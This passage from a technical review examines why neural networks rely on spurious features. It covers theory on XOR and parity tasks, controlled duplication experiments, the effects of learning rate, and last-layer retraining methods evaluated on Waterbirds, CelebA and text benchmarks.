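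The network has two layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, sets it to zero if it is negative (a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU), and multiplies the result by an outer weight a. The network's output is the average over all neurons. Four neurons are enough to represent XOR exactly. Both layers start from small random weights and train together by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

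Training goes through three phases. In the table, η is the step size and θ is the size of the starting weights.

| Phase | Steps, up to a constant factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign alignment | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's spurious weight takes the sign of its outer weight |
| Spurious growth | log log d / η | The spurious weights grow exponentially |
| Suppression | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Majority margins become large and the XOR part barely grows |

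Sign alignment happens because a neuron with a positive outer weight raises the output whenever it is active. It lowers the loss most if it is active when the third input is +1, so training makes its spurious weight positive. By the same reasoning, training makes the spurious weight negative for neurons with negative outer weights.

After that, each step increases the size of a neuron's spurious weight by roughly η times the sum of its current size and θ, so the weight grows exponentially. The part of the neuron aligned with XOR can also grow exponentially, but the term that starts this growth is about √d times smaller. This is because a neuron gets information about XOR only from examples in which the first two inputs determine whether it is active. On other examples, it is either inactive or linear in those inputs, and a linear function carries no information about XOR. When there are many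 noise inputs, the first two rarely determine whether a neuron is active at the start of training. By the end of this phase, the network predicts the third input on almost every example.

Two effects then hinder learning of the XOR part. Majority examples now have large positive margins, so each contributes little to the gradient. Minority examples have equally large negative margins and each contributes much more, but there are few of them. The large spurious weight also increasingly determines by itself whether a neuron is active, so even fewer examples provide information about XOR.

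The theorem describes the network after about log d / η steps. If the minority share 1 − p shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, then with high probability majority accuracy is within d^(−C) of 1 and minority accuracy is within d^(−C) of 0, for some large constant C. Without the spurious input, a sample of size d · polylog(d) would be enough to learn XOR. The theorem covers samples of about this size if the starting weights are not too small. With much smaller starting weights, it requires far larger batches, and the network still fails on the minority.

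This failure can occur even when there are many minority examples. For example, if the minority share is 1/log² d, every batch the theorem requires contains more minority examples than there are input dimensions. The majority still outweighs them because it is so much larger.

The condition on the minority share, 1 − p, comes from a limit on the spurious margin. During suppression, the average margin γ rises as long as 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) is below p, so it would level off at ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the label given the spurious feature alone (2.20 for p = 0.9). The proof requires γ to rise to about log log d, which is possible only if the minority share is below about 1/log d. Any fixed p below 1, such as the 0.95 of Waterbirds, violates this condition once d is large enough.

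### A constant minority share

For fixed p, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation. They trained networks with 10 neurons and 100 inputs, using 5,000 fresh examples per step. When the minority was large enough, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons began learning XOR around step 500. Neurons with a large XOR part had a small spurious part, and vice versa. The spurious neurons never disappeared completely, but networks of 50 neurons eventually labelled both groups perfectly.

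The calculation follows a single neuron that has already learned the spurious feature. Its XOR part catches up with its spurious part at time

τ = ln(√γ* / w₀) / (2p(1 − p)γ*), with γ* = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where w₀ is the initial size of the XOR part and time is the number of steps multiplied by η. For w₀ = 0.001, the formula gives 18 at p = 0.9, 84 at p = 0.99 and 571 at p = 0.999. The delay is finite for any p below 1, but a tenfold smaller minority makes it roughly five to seven times as long.

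The formula is less useful for weak correlations. At p = 0.6 it gives a time of 33, longer than at p = 0.9, because the simplified model sets the neuron's outer weight equal to its spurious weight. A weak spurious feature then keeps both weights small, which also slows the learning of XOR.

The calculation is compatible with the theorem, which describes the network after log d / η steps. When the minority share shrinks as fast as the theorem requires, the catch-up time is far longer than that. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with more training.

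### How complexity and correlation set the delay

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied how hard the core and spurious features were to learn. Some features were *parities*, the product of k inputs that are each +1 or −1. XOR is a parity of two inputs with the sign reversed. Other features were *staircases*, the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to a product of k inputs. Learning the short products helps a network learn the longer ones, so the computation needed to learn a staircase grows polynomially with its degree k, while for a parity it grows exponentially. The core and spurious features used separate inputs, and the spurious one usually had the lower degree.

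The experiments trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on fresh examples and measured how long the predictions took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning. Raising p had little effect up to about 0.8, after which the delay increased steeply. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

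Part of the delay comes from the spurious feature's head start. For parities of degree s (spurious) and c (core) among n inputs, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the first gradient favours the spurious feature by a factor of roughly (2p − 1)·n^((c−s)/2). With n = 20, s = 4 and c = 10, the term n^((c−s)/2) is 8,000. The factor 2p − 1 also sets the first step in the four-point task.

The rest comes from the loss that remains once the network has learned the spurious feature. Suppose its output is ln(p/(1 − p)) in the direction of the spurious feature, which is the best prediction from that feature alone. Each majority example then pushes with strength 1 − p and each minority example with strength p. Weighted by group size, the total is

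p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

compared with ½ if the network had learned nothing. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore multiplied by 4p(1 − p), which is 0.96 at p = 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

This curve is nearly flat for weak correlations and falls sharply near 1, which would explain much of the threshold near 0.8. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the spurious feature has the larger initial gradient only above some value of p. But by their formula that value is barely above 0.5 for degrees 4 and 10, so the shrinking gradient seems to explain the threshold better.

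The slowdown eases as the network learns the core feature, with the gradient factor rising from 0.36 to 0.6 at p = 0.9. Qiu and colleagues state that the best spurious margin goes to zero as the core margin grows without limit, but their loss function implies that it tends to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), the same ceiling as in the four-point task. Under these idealised assumptions, a network that builds its own features keeps its spurious contribution, as the linear classifier does.

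The experiments support this. At high p, the neurons that encoded the spurious feature kept their weights through long training, even with regularisation. At p = 0.6, those weights declined as the network learned the core feature. Core and spurious features again occupied separate neurons. Qiu and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a neuron whose spurious weights are large enough receives no gradient towards a core parity. Such neurons use up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

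### Early training in linearised networks

The head start also appears in a more tractable setting. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse wide two-layer networks trained on squared error. For a short initial period, the output of such a network is close to a linear function of its input. If the classes are equally large, their formulas give

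spurious contribution / core contribution = (2p − 1)·‖v_s‖² / ‖v_c‖²,

where v_s and v_c are the vectors that represent the spurious and core features in the input. For equally large features and p = 0.9, reliance starts at 0.8, as it does in the four-point task. The condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* for the minority loss to rise at first has a similar form: the strength of the spurious feature times 2p − 1 must exceed the strength of the core feature.

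Yang and colleagues also bound how much the core feature contributes to the network's output at the end of the linear stage. For majority examples, the contribution is at most about √2·R_s/R_c, where R is a feature's noise divided by its size, and s and c denote the spurious and core features. If R is ten times smaller for the background than for the animal, the animal contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. Like the XOR theorem, this result requires the minority share to shrink towards zero, in this case as the dataset grows.

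Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, drop the linear approximation and allow a fixed p. Their network cubes each neuron's input, so a feature's weight grows in proportion to its own square, and a small difference in growth rate soon becomes a large difference in weight. If two weights start out equal and one has a growth coefficient 10% larger, the other has grown only elevenfold by the time the first becomes large. Because the starting weights are tiny, the slower feature is still almost unlearned at that point. The network learns the spurious feature first if β_s³(2p − 1) exceeds β_c³, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At p = 0.9, the spurious feature needs to be only about 8% stronger. The theorem evaluates the network soon after it has learned the spurious feature, so it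 does not show whether the network would later learn the core feature.

### Which remedies the theory supports

*Just Train Twice* is a popular method for data without group labels. It trains a network briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority, and trains again with those examples upweighted. This assumes that at some point the network has learned the spurious feature but not the core one. The XOR result supports this assumption, but it also suggests that if the first round of training stops before the growth phase ends, the errors may not yet match the minority group.

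Staircase functions undermine methods like *Just Train Twice*, because a network can learn both features gradually and at the same time. Qiu and colleagues tested *Just Train Twice* and a similar method on 60,000 examples with p = 0.9 and degrees of 10 and 14. The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups (examples in both sets divided by examples in either) never reached 0.5. Retraining with the best inferred group gave a worst-group accuracy of only 42%.

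Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. It helps if separate neurons encode the core and spurious features, because a new head can then drop the spurious neurons. In the parity task, retraining on balanced data reduced the average head weight from 1.53 to 0.57 on core neurons and from 0.97 to 0.01 on spurious neurons.

But if the core feature has barely grown from its random start, as in the XOR theorem, retraining the last layer can help only a little. The staircase experiment with limited data gave an intermediate result. Ordinary training gave a correlation of 0.56 with the core feature on balanced data, and retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 0.62. A network trained on balanced data from the beginning reached 0.76. Most of the gap therefore came from the representation, which retraining the last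 layer does not change.

Balancing the groups from the start raises the minority share, which slows the growth of the spurious feature and reduces the suppression of the core feature. Deng and colleagues propose a less demanding version that trains on a small balanced subset first and then gradually adds the remaining data. In their model, the spurious feature receives no gradient during the balanced stage.

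The theoretical case for penalising large outputs is weaker. *Gradient Starvation* recommends such a penalty because it removes the interaction between features from the paper's equations. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a preference for the majority can remain even when training controls the margins. It studies linear networks trained on squared error, which already discourages outputs that overshoot the label. Suppose the data form clusters whose centres are perpendicular unit vectors, and let v be the average variance within the clusters. The weight along the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data then has size π/(v + π). With v = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33, whereas both get 1 when there is no variance.

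### What fresh samples leave out

The XOR theorem and the main experiments of Qiu and colleagues use new examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise any of them. Minority examples keep a high loss until the network learns the core feature, and this loss eventually drives that learning. Real training uses the same examples many times, which can let the network reduce the loss by memorising them instead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes this loophole in a small artificial task. The network learned the spurious feature first and then shifted to the core one when the inputs had no dimensions unique to each example. When such dimensions were included, it memorised the minority examples, and the training loss fell to zero before it had learned to rely on the core feature.

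Larger networks also show evidence of this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a small set of neurons that strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples but barely affects it on majority examples. When Qiu and colleagues limited the parity task to 20,000 examples, many runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature. Theory that assumes fresh samples therefore probably understates how hard the core feature is to learn from a small dataset.

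Pretraining reduces reliance on the spurious feature. These proofs all assume random initial weights, whereas a pretrained network may already represent the core feature before it sees the new task. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues on images that paired a core picture with a spurious one, pretrained networks relied little on the spurious picture across a range of difficulties and values of p. On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights failed to learn the core feature at all.

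The proofs also don't cover attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of an input. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that even a third layer would make their analysis considerably harder, and that real data may contain many core and spurious features that compete at once.

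## Controlled experiments that separate the two effects

When a network trains on data with a spurious correlation, the statistical and geometric skews usually affect it at the same time, so either could cause low accuracy on flipped test data. The max-margin classifier on Binary-MNIST isolated the geometric skew, but nobody can compute the end point of training for a deep network whose features change as it learns. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore built datasets in which only the number of examples differs.

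### Duplicating the majority

Nagarajan and colleagues started with images that had no spurious feature and made two copies of each, adding a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Together the copies formed a control dataset with p = 0.5. To make a skewed dataset, they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones by about ten to one.

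Duplicates add no new constraint for the max-margin classifier, and both groups contain the same distinct images, so the norm ratio κ is 1. A linear classifier trained forever would therefore ignore the spurious feature on either dataset. If a classifier relies on that feature more when trained on the skewed data, the cause must be the path training takes before it converges.

The first experiment used 30,000 Binary-MNIST digits and a three-layer fully connected network. The spurious feature was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The control dataset had 60,000 images and the skewed one had 330,000.

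The second experiment used a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each class had its own pattern of coloured lines. Nagarajan and colleagues made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, one with each pattern, which gave 50,000 control images. They then added 405,000 duplicates of the images whose pattern matched their class. By these counts, the final set had 410,000 matching images and 45,000 mismatched ones, a ratio of slightly over nine to one.

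The spurious feature had a strength of 0.1 or 1.0 in training. At test time they changed that strength and tested separately on images where the feature always agreed with the label and images where it never did. In both tasks, the network trained on skewed data was more vulnerable to these changes. The results appear as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Training length is unlikely to explain the difference. With the same number of passes over the data, the network trained on skewed data takes more steps only because it has more majority images. It sees each minority image exactly as often as the control network does.

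The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. Overall accuracy was low with only 5,000 distinct photographs, and the control network also lost some accuracy when the lines changed, although its data had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how networks learn representations.

The design shows that an imbalance in the number of examples is enough to increase a network's reliance on the spurious feature, but it doesn't show how much of the reliance in ordinary training comes from that imbalance. Duplicating minority examples instead would equalise the numbers and leave the geometry skewed. Sagawa and colleagues came close to testing that case when they trained networks with reweighting, and the large networks still had high worst-group error.

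### Lines, tints and a camera fault

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether geometric reasoning extends beyond linear classifiers and obvious correlations. The first three tests in this table used a ResNet.

| Test | Training images | Change at test time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured line | CIFAR-10; half carry the line pattern of their own class | Pattern no longer goes with the class | Falls by about 10% or more |
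| Tint | Cats and dogs; 99.9% bluish and 0.1% greenish, whatever the label | All images greenish | Falls by about 20% or more |
| Camera fault | CIFAR-10; a line in the blue channel, whatever the label | Line becomes brighter | Falls by about 27% or more |
| Many weak pixels | Digits with a second channel, in which each pixel agrees with the label 55% or 60% of the time | Every pixel disagrees | Falls to zero |

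The proposed explanation for the coloured line is that a ResNet's weights must move further to fit more of CIFAR-10, and using the lines to fit part of the data reduces that movement. But this test did not use duplication, and each class's own pattern was nine times as common as any other single pattern. A statistical skew was therefore present too, so the drop is not evidence that geometry alone has an effect.

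The tinted photographs contain a less visible spurious feature. In a bluish photograph, the blue channel holds the picture at 95% brightness and the green channel at 5%. In a greenish one, the proportions are reversed. Adding the channels always gives the original picture. Subtracting green from blue gives 0.9 times the picture for bluish photographs and −0.9 times the picture for greenish ones.

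A classifier can therefore enlarge its margins on nearly all the training data by using the difference between the channels. That difference points to the wrong label on greenish photographs, but only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish. The failure diminished when 10% of the images were greenish. That fits the explanation, but the same improvement would occur if the network had failed because it had seen too few greenish images.

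In a similar test on digits, accuracy fell when the training images were brighter in one channel and the test images appeared only in the other. In a control where both channels were equally bright in training, the network was robust to the same change, which supports the explanation based on the difference between channels.

The camera fault experiment has the most direct control. The blue channel contained both the line and a copy of the photograph at about a ninth of its normal contrast. The network could use that copy to recognise objects, so it put weight on the channel, and a brighter line then disturbed its output. When Nagarajan and colleagues removed the photograph from the blue channel, leaving only the line, brightening the line did no harm. Random noise did not cause the failure either, presumably because it did not line up with the learned weights. The line was uncorrelated with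 the label throughout, so a network's sensitivity to a feature does not prove that it learned a correlation between that feature and the label.

The last test resembles the earlier example in which 20 background details together outweigh the core feature. Even if each pixel agrees with the label only 55% of the time, a majority vote of the 784 pixels gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

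### How predictive a feature is, and how easy it is to extract

The duplication experiment holds the features fixed and varies their correlation with the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) also varies how easily a network can extract each feature. The paper defines a feature's *predictivity* as the share of examples in which it indicates the right label, and its *availability* as how easily a network can extract it.

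Their artificial data had two noisy features embedded in 100 input dimensions. The core feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the spurious one in at most 90%. They made the spurious feature more available by multiplying it by a constant, or made the core feature less available by passing it through extra random network layers. Because both features are noisy, the best classifier uses both, so they scored each network by how much more its decisions followed the spurious feature than the best classifier's did.

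When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were clearly biased towards a spurious feature with 85% predictivity when it was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but one hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to create a bias.

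The linear result seems to conflict with the failure of Puli and colleagues' linear model, probably because the two studies used different data and losses. Hermann and colleagues used squared error, far more examples than informative directions, and no noise inputs. In that setting, a linear model can compensate for a small feature with a large weight. Puli and colleagues used logistic loss and many noise inputs, which made it easier to memorise the minority examples.

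Hermann and colleagues also analysed wide two-layer networks with the neural tangent kernel. They proved that a linear network's sensitivity to a feature does not depend on amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is its mean, which increases with predictivity. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to means of 1.28 and 1.04, so a ReLU network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification exceeded the other's by a factor of about 1.24. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, and the proof assumes little variation within each class and approximates the kernel.

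In images, size is one form of availability. Hermann and colleagues drew a square whose colour encoded the core feature and a circle whose colour encoded the spurious one. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, an 18-layer ResNet was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than animals do, which may be one reason networks use them.

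Lim and colleagues proposed measuring availability without altering the images, using a score for how closely a set of labels lines up with the directions that a network's tangent kernel learns fastest. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the spurious feature scored higher than the true labels. However, they chose those labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which makes a high score less surprising. In a cleaner test, on digits with a patch in one corner, the score rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. They also found that the score can miss a spurious feature when a stronger one is present.

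### Large learning rates

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports experiments with networks trained at different constant *learning rates* (step sizes) until they labelled every training image correctly. In the test images, the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the rate at which training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the range of rates, in per cent.

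| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Minority share | Fully connected | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit colour | 2.5% | 72.7–76.1 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% | 69.3–72.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 object | Digit | 10% | 35.2–35.4 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 |
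| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption | 10% | 46.9–51.9 | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 |

The minority share was 25% for the fully connected networks on the last two datasets. The flat result for MNIST-CIFAR is weak evidence because the learning rates tested on it spanned only a factor of ten. On a Boolean parity task, a fully connected network improved from 55.3% to 85.7%. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group result improved from 40.9% to 48.2%.

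Other training settings could produce similar gains. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.2% across momentum values and from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes. Higher momentum increases each gradient's total effect on the weights, much as a larger learning rate does.

The proposed mechanism starts early in training, when the network predicts mainly from the spurious feature. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on minority examples. These examples then dominate the gradient, as if they had more weight in the loss.

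Minority examples can dominate the loss and gradient as the margin grows. Suppose a network uses only colour, which matches the label in a fraction p = 0.975 of examples, and gives every majority example a margin of m and every minority example a margin of −m. At m = 1, the minority supplies 10% of the loss and 7% of the gradient. At m = 5, it supplies 95% of the loss and 79% of the gradient. With very small steps, m would level off at ln 39, about 3.7. A large step can overshoot that point and cause a strong correction.

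Two observations support this mechanism. Across datasets, test accuracy was higher when minority examples' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. On Colored MNIST with a large learning rate, neurons that responded mainly to the digit's shape after about ten steps nearly always still did at the end of training, while those that responded mainly to colour often changed. Both are correlations, and the paper does not claim a full explanation of the training dynamics.

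Puli and colleagues had suggested instead that large learning rates make margins more equal across examples. The new experiments on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST count against that suggestion, because the average losses of the majority and minority groups were closer at small learning rates than at large ones.

### Whether the theory of step sizes explains the gains

If large learning rates only acted like longer training, as they mostly do in the four-point task, networks with small learning rates should catch up when trained for longer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested this by continuing until the training loss fell below 0.00001, which takes much longer in the linear theory. Test accuracy changed very little at either small or large learning rates.

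The benefits also come at different times. Normalised gradient descent helps mainly late in training. But a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 gained nearly all the benefit of a large learning rate within the first 1,000 steps, and lowering the rate after that made little difference.

In a linear classifier, overshooting alone does not reproduce the gains. One example uses p = 0.9, a spurious feature twice as large as the core one, logistic loss and a step size of 10. After the first step, the core feature contributes 5 and the spurious feature 16, so the classifier confidently misclassifies every minority example. The next three steps correct this, bringing the contributions to 7.7 and 5.1. Because the minority margin is now positive, the strong corrections stop while reliance is still 0.66, and further training lowers it only slowly.

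A better explanation probably involves feature learning. A large corrective step can disrupt neurons that encode the spurious feature, letting other neurons learn the core feature. With small steps, the network can keep encoding the spurious feature and memorise the minority examples instead. This explanation fits the theory of networks that learn their own features, but nobody has derived the measured gains from that theory.

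### From planted features to natural ones

Researchers who plant a feature in images can change its correlation with the label, its size and its position without changing anything else. They can also produce the same photograph with either value of the feature, which the duplication experiment requires and natural data almost never provide. Planted features are therefore well suited to testing whether a mechanism can operate in a network.

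Controlled experiments are less useful for estimating how much an effect matters in practice, because the experimenter chooses the feature's availability. Hermann and colleagues' results imply that a larger or brighter planted feature can produce more reliance at the same correlation strength. A planted line also looks nearly the same in every image, whereas natural backgrounds vary and may depend on the object. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that earlier layers usually do more to encode the spurious feature, while later ones do more to lose the core feature. This pattern varies enough across datasets and architectures that the paper recommends choosing which layers to adjust case by case.

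Researchers often have no labels showing which natural features are spurious, so the learning-rate experiments on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 estimated how much of each prediction came from pixels outside the object. Networks trained with large learning rates used the background less and were more accurate. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond planted features, but background pixels are only a proxy for spurious features, since some backgrounds carry real information about the object.

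Hermann and colleagues altered the natural backgrounds in Waterbirds images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on images in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a misleading background fell much further than it would for a classifier that weighted the two features optimally. Some of this gap may be due to the difficulty of learning to recognise birds from only 1,200 training images. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. The same kinds of change affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer trained on the birds, though pretraining reduced the harm.

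## Measurements on pretrained image and text models

A pretrained network can misclassify minority examples because its representation lacks the core feature, or because its final layer gives the spurious feature too much weight. Refitting the final layer helps to tell these cases apart because it reweights existing features without adding new ones. On the image benchmarks, the main cause is the final layer's weighting. On text, the gains from refitting are smaller and harder to interpret.

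### What a new last layer can recover

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on group-balanced data, a method they called *deep feature reweighting*. Chaudhuri and colleagues got large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA from balanced retraining that left the representation unchanged. The networks had therefore already learned enough about birds and hair to classify most images from minority groups correctly.

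Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, obtained gains of a similar kind without group labels and with a much more limited change to the head. Their method, MARLA, starts from a fine-tuned network and a held-out fifth of the training data. It weights each held-out example by e^(γ(1 − q)), where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and γ is a constant. It then finds the few directions in which the weighted representations vary most, and adds to the class scores a correction that depends only on those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

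| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | With MARLA's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 82.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 69.7 |

Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6% on CheXpert but held steady or rose on the other four datasets. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction change the whole head, worst-group accuracy was only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert. Much of the error that can be corrected therefore seems to lie along a few directions of the representation, and a less restricted correction also picks up unhelpful patterns.

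The gain on MultiNLI is small. When Hill and colleagues balanced only the classes in this dataset, ordinary fine-tuning beat every form of last-layer retraining they tested. A failed refit is ambiguous because the representation may lack a core feature that a linear head can use, as in the staircase experiment by Qiu and colleagues, or the held-out data may contain the same correlation as the training data.

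### A test of the max-margin explanation

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer on held-out examples could raise worst-group accuracy even when those examples were as imbalanced as the training set. This puzzled theorists, and Hill and colleagues expected the max-margin limit to explain it.

Their hypothesis began with *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. If the majority dominates that average, the original head would learn to separate majority examples and do badly on minority ones. Collapse occurs only on training data, so held-out representations would still be spread out. Gradient descent on these would approach a max-margin classifier, which Chaudhuri and colleagues had shown achieves the best possible worst-group accuracy under certain conditions on the tails of the data.

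To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

(1/K)·tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † denotes a pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero if the classes collapse. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. After an initial drop the measure stayed roughly constant, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, so the contrast that the hypothesis needs was missing.

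They then retrained the last layer with unregularised logistic loss and compared the direction of the resulting weights with that of a max-margin classifier fitted to the same held-out representations. The directions still had not converged after ten times the usual number of steps, which agrees with the slow convergence that Soudry and colleagues proved.

However, the run used a step size of 0.001, compared with 0.01 in the other retraining experiments, so ten times the steps covered roughly the same training time as an ordinary run. The result is good evidence that last-layer retraining, as people normally do it, stops far from the max-margin limit. It is weaker evidence of how close a run with ten times the training time would get, though the slow logarithmic decline on the four points suggests that the extra time would not help much.

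Hill and colleagues also checked whether groups with larger minimum margins on the held-out data had higher test accuracy. The middle column of the table gives the correlation across groups in each dataset. The last column is for a comparison of group balance described below.

| Dataset | Minimum margin and group accuracy | Retrained and ordinary worst-group accuracy as group balance varies |
|---|---|---|
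| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The minimum margin predicts group accuracy poorly in these data. However, this test is weaker than the convergence test, because the margin used here leaves out misclassified examples and is not divided by the length of the weight vector. A group with many errors can therefore still have a large minimum margin, and all margins grow as the weights grow.

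Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA, with no collapse during normal training, slow convergence, and correlations of 0.16 to 0.47 between margin and accuracy. The findings are therefore not specific to ResNets.

### Group balance as the explanation

Hill and colleagues next varied the size of the minority group in each class from 5% to 100% of the majority group. They set this ratio separately for the training and held-out sets and kept the total number of examples constant. A ratio of 5% corresponds to p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and a ratio of 100% to p = 0.5. They compared each retrained network with one that had received the held-out examples as ordinary training data, so both had the same amount of data.

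Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. A retrained head also reached about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained from the start on data with the same balance, most strikingly on CivilComments. The correlations in the last column of the table support this, but each is computed from only five balance ratios, and two accuracies can be correlated without being equal. These results match the earlier four-point calculation, in which switching to balanced data removed reliance on the spurious feature far faster than longer training did.

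More balance between groups is generally better, but MultiNLI was an exception. Its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, because the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples.

Retraining on imbalanced held-out data has little of the benefit that earlier work reported. On the standard versions of the benchmarks, retraining without any balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. The earlier gains on Waterbirds came from using half of the validation set as held-out data. The validation set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so p is almost exactly 0.5. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier work compared retraining with networks already damaged by a poor choice of class balancing.

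Balancing the classes can also change the balance of the groups, without requiring group labels. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, but 2.9% if the data is rebalanced so that half the people are blond and half are dark-haired. In Waterbirds, about 5% of each class belongs to its minority group, so class balancing leaves p at 0.95. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing has no effect there.

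*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) also retrains the last layer, and it uses the network's mistakes to balance the data better. It weights each held-out example by e^(−γq), where q is again the probability of the correct label, and also adjusts for class size. At γ = 4, an example with q = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with q = 0.9. Minority examples tend to have low q, so they get more weight. At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes.

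Worst-group accuracy also depends on how developers balance the data. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, giving minority groups extra weight or sampling them more often, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training. When they retrained only the last layer on CelebA, discarding majority examples consistently worked better than either of those methods.

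A network fine-tuned on CelebA with extra weight on the smaller class had very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data brought that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's. This is strong evidence that the failure was in the last layer's weights rather than in the representation. Hill and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training learns the core feature, or how balanced retraining shifts weight towards it.

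### Loss weights for a small held-out set

The effect of loss weights fades as training approaches the max-margin limit only if the data are separable. According to *Thumb on the Scale*, the held-out data used for last-layer retraining are often not separable, so loss weights still matter there. The usual weight for a minority example is the ratio of majority-group size to minority-group size, but this is optimal only when there are far more examples than features.

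The paper derives a correction for smaller samples. It models two classes as round Gaussian clouds and fits a linear classifier by squared error, with the number of features d and the number of examples n growing in proportion. Let δ = d/n, and let π be the minority share. The minority weight that gives both classes the same error is

(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1]·δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio. The second term vanishes when the classes are equal in size or when n is much larger than d. This weight also minimises the larger of the two errors if raising the minority weight always lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's, as it did in the paper's simulations.

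For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. The table gives the errors that follow from the paper's equations when each class centre lies two standard deviations from the origin.

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Usual weight, 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
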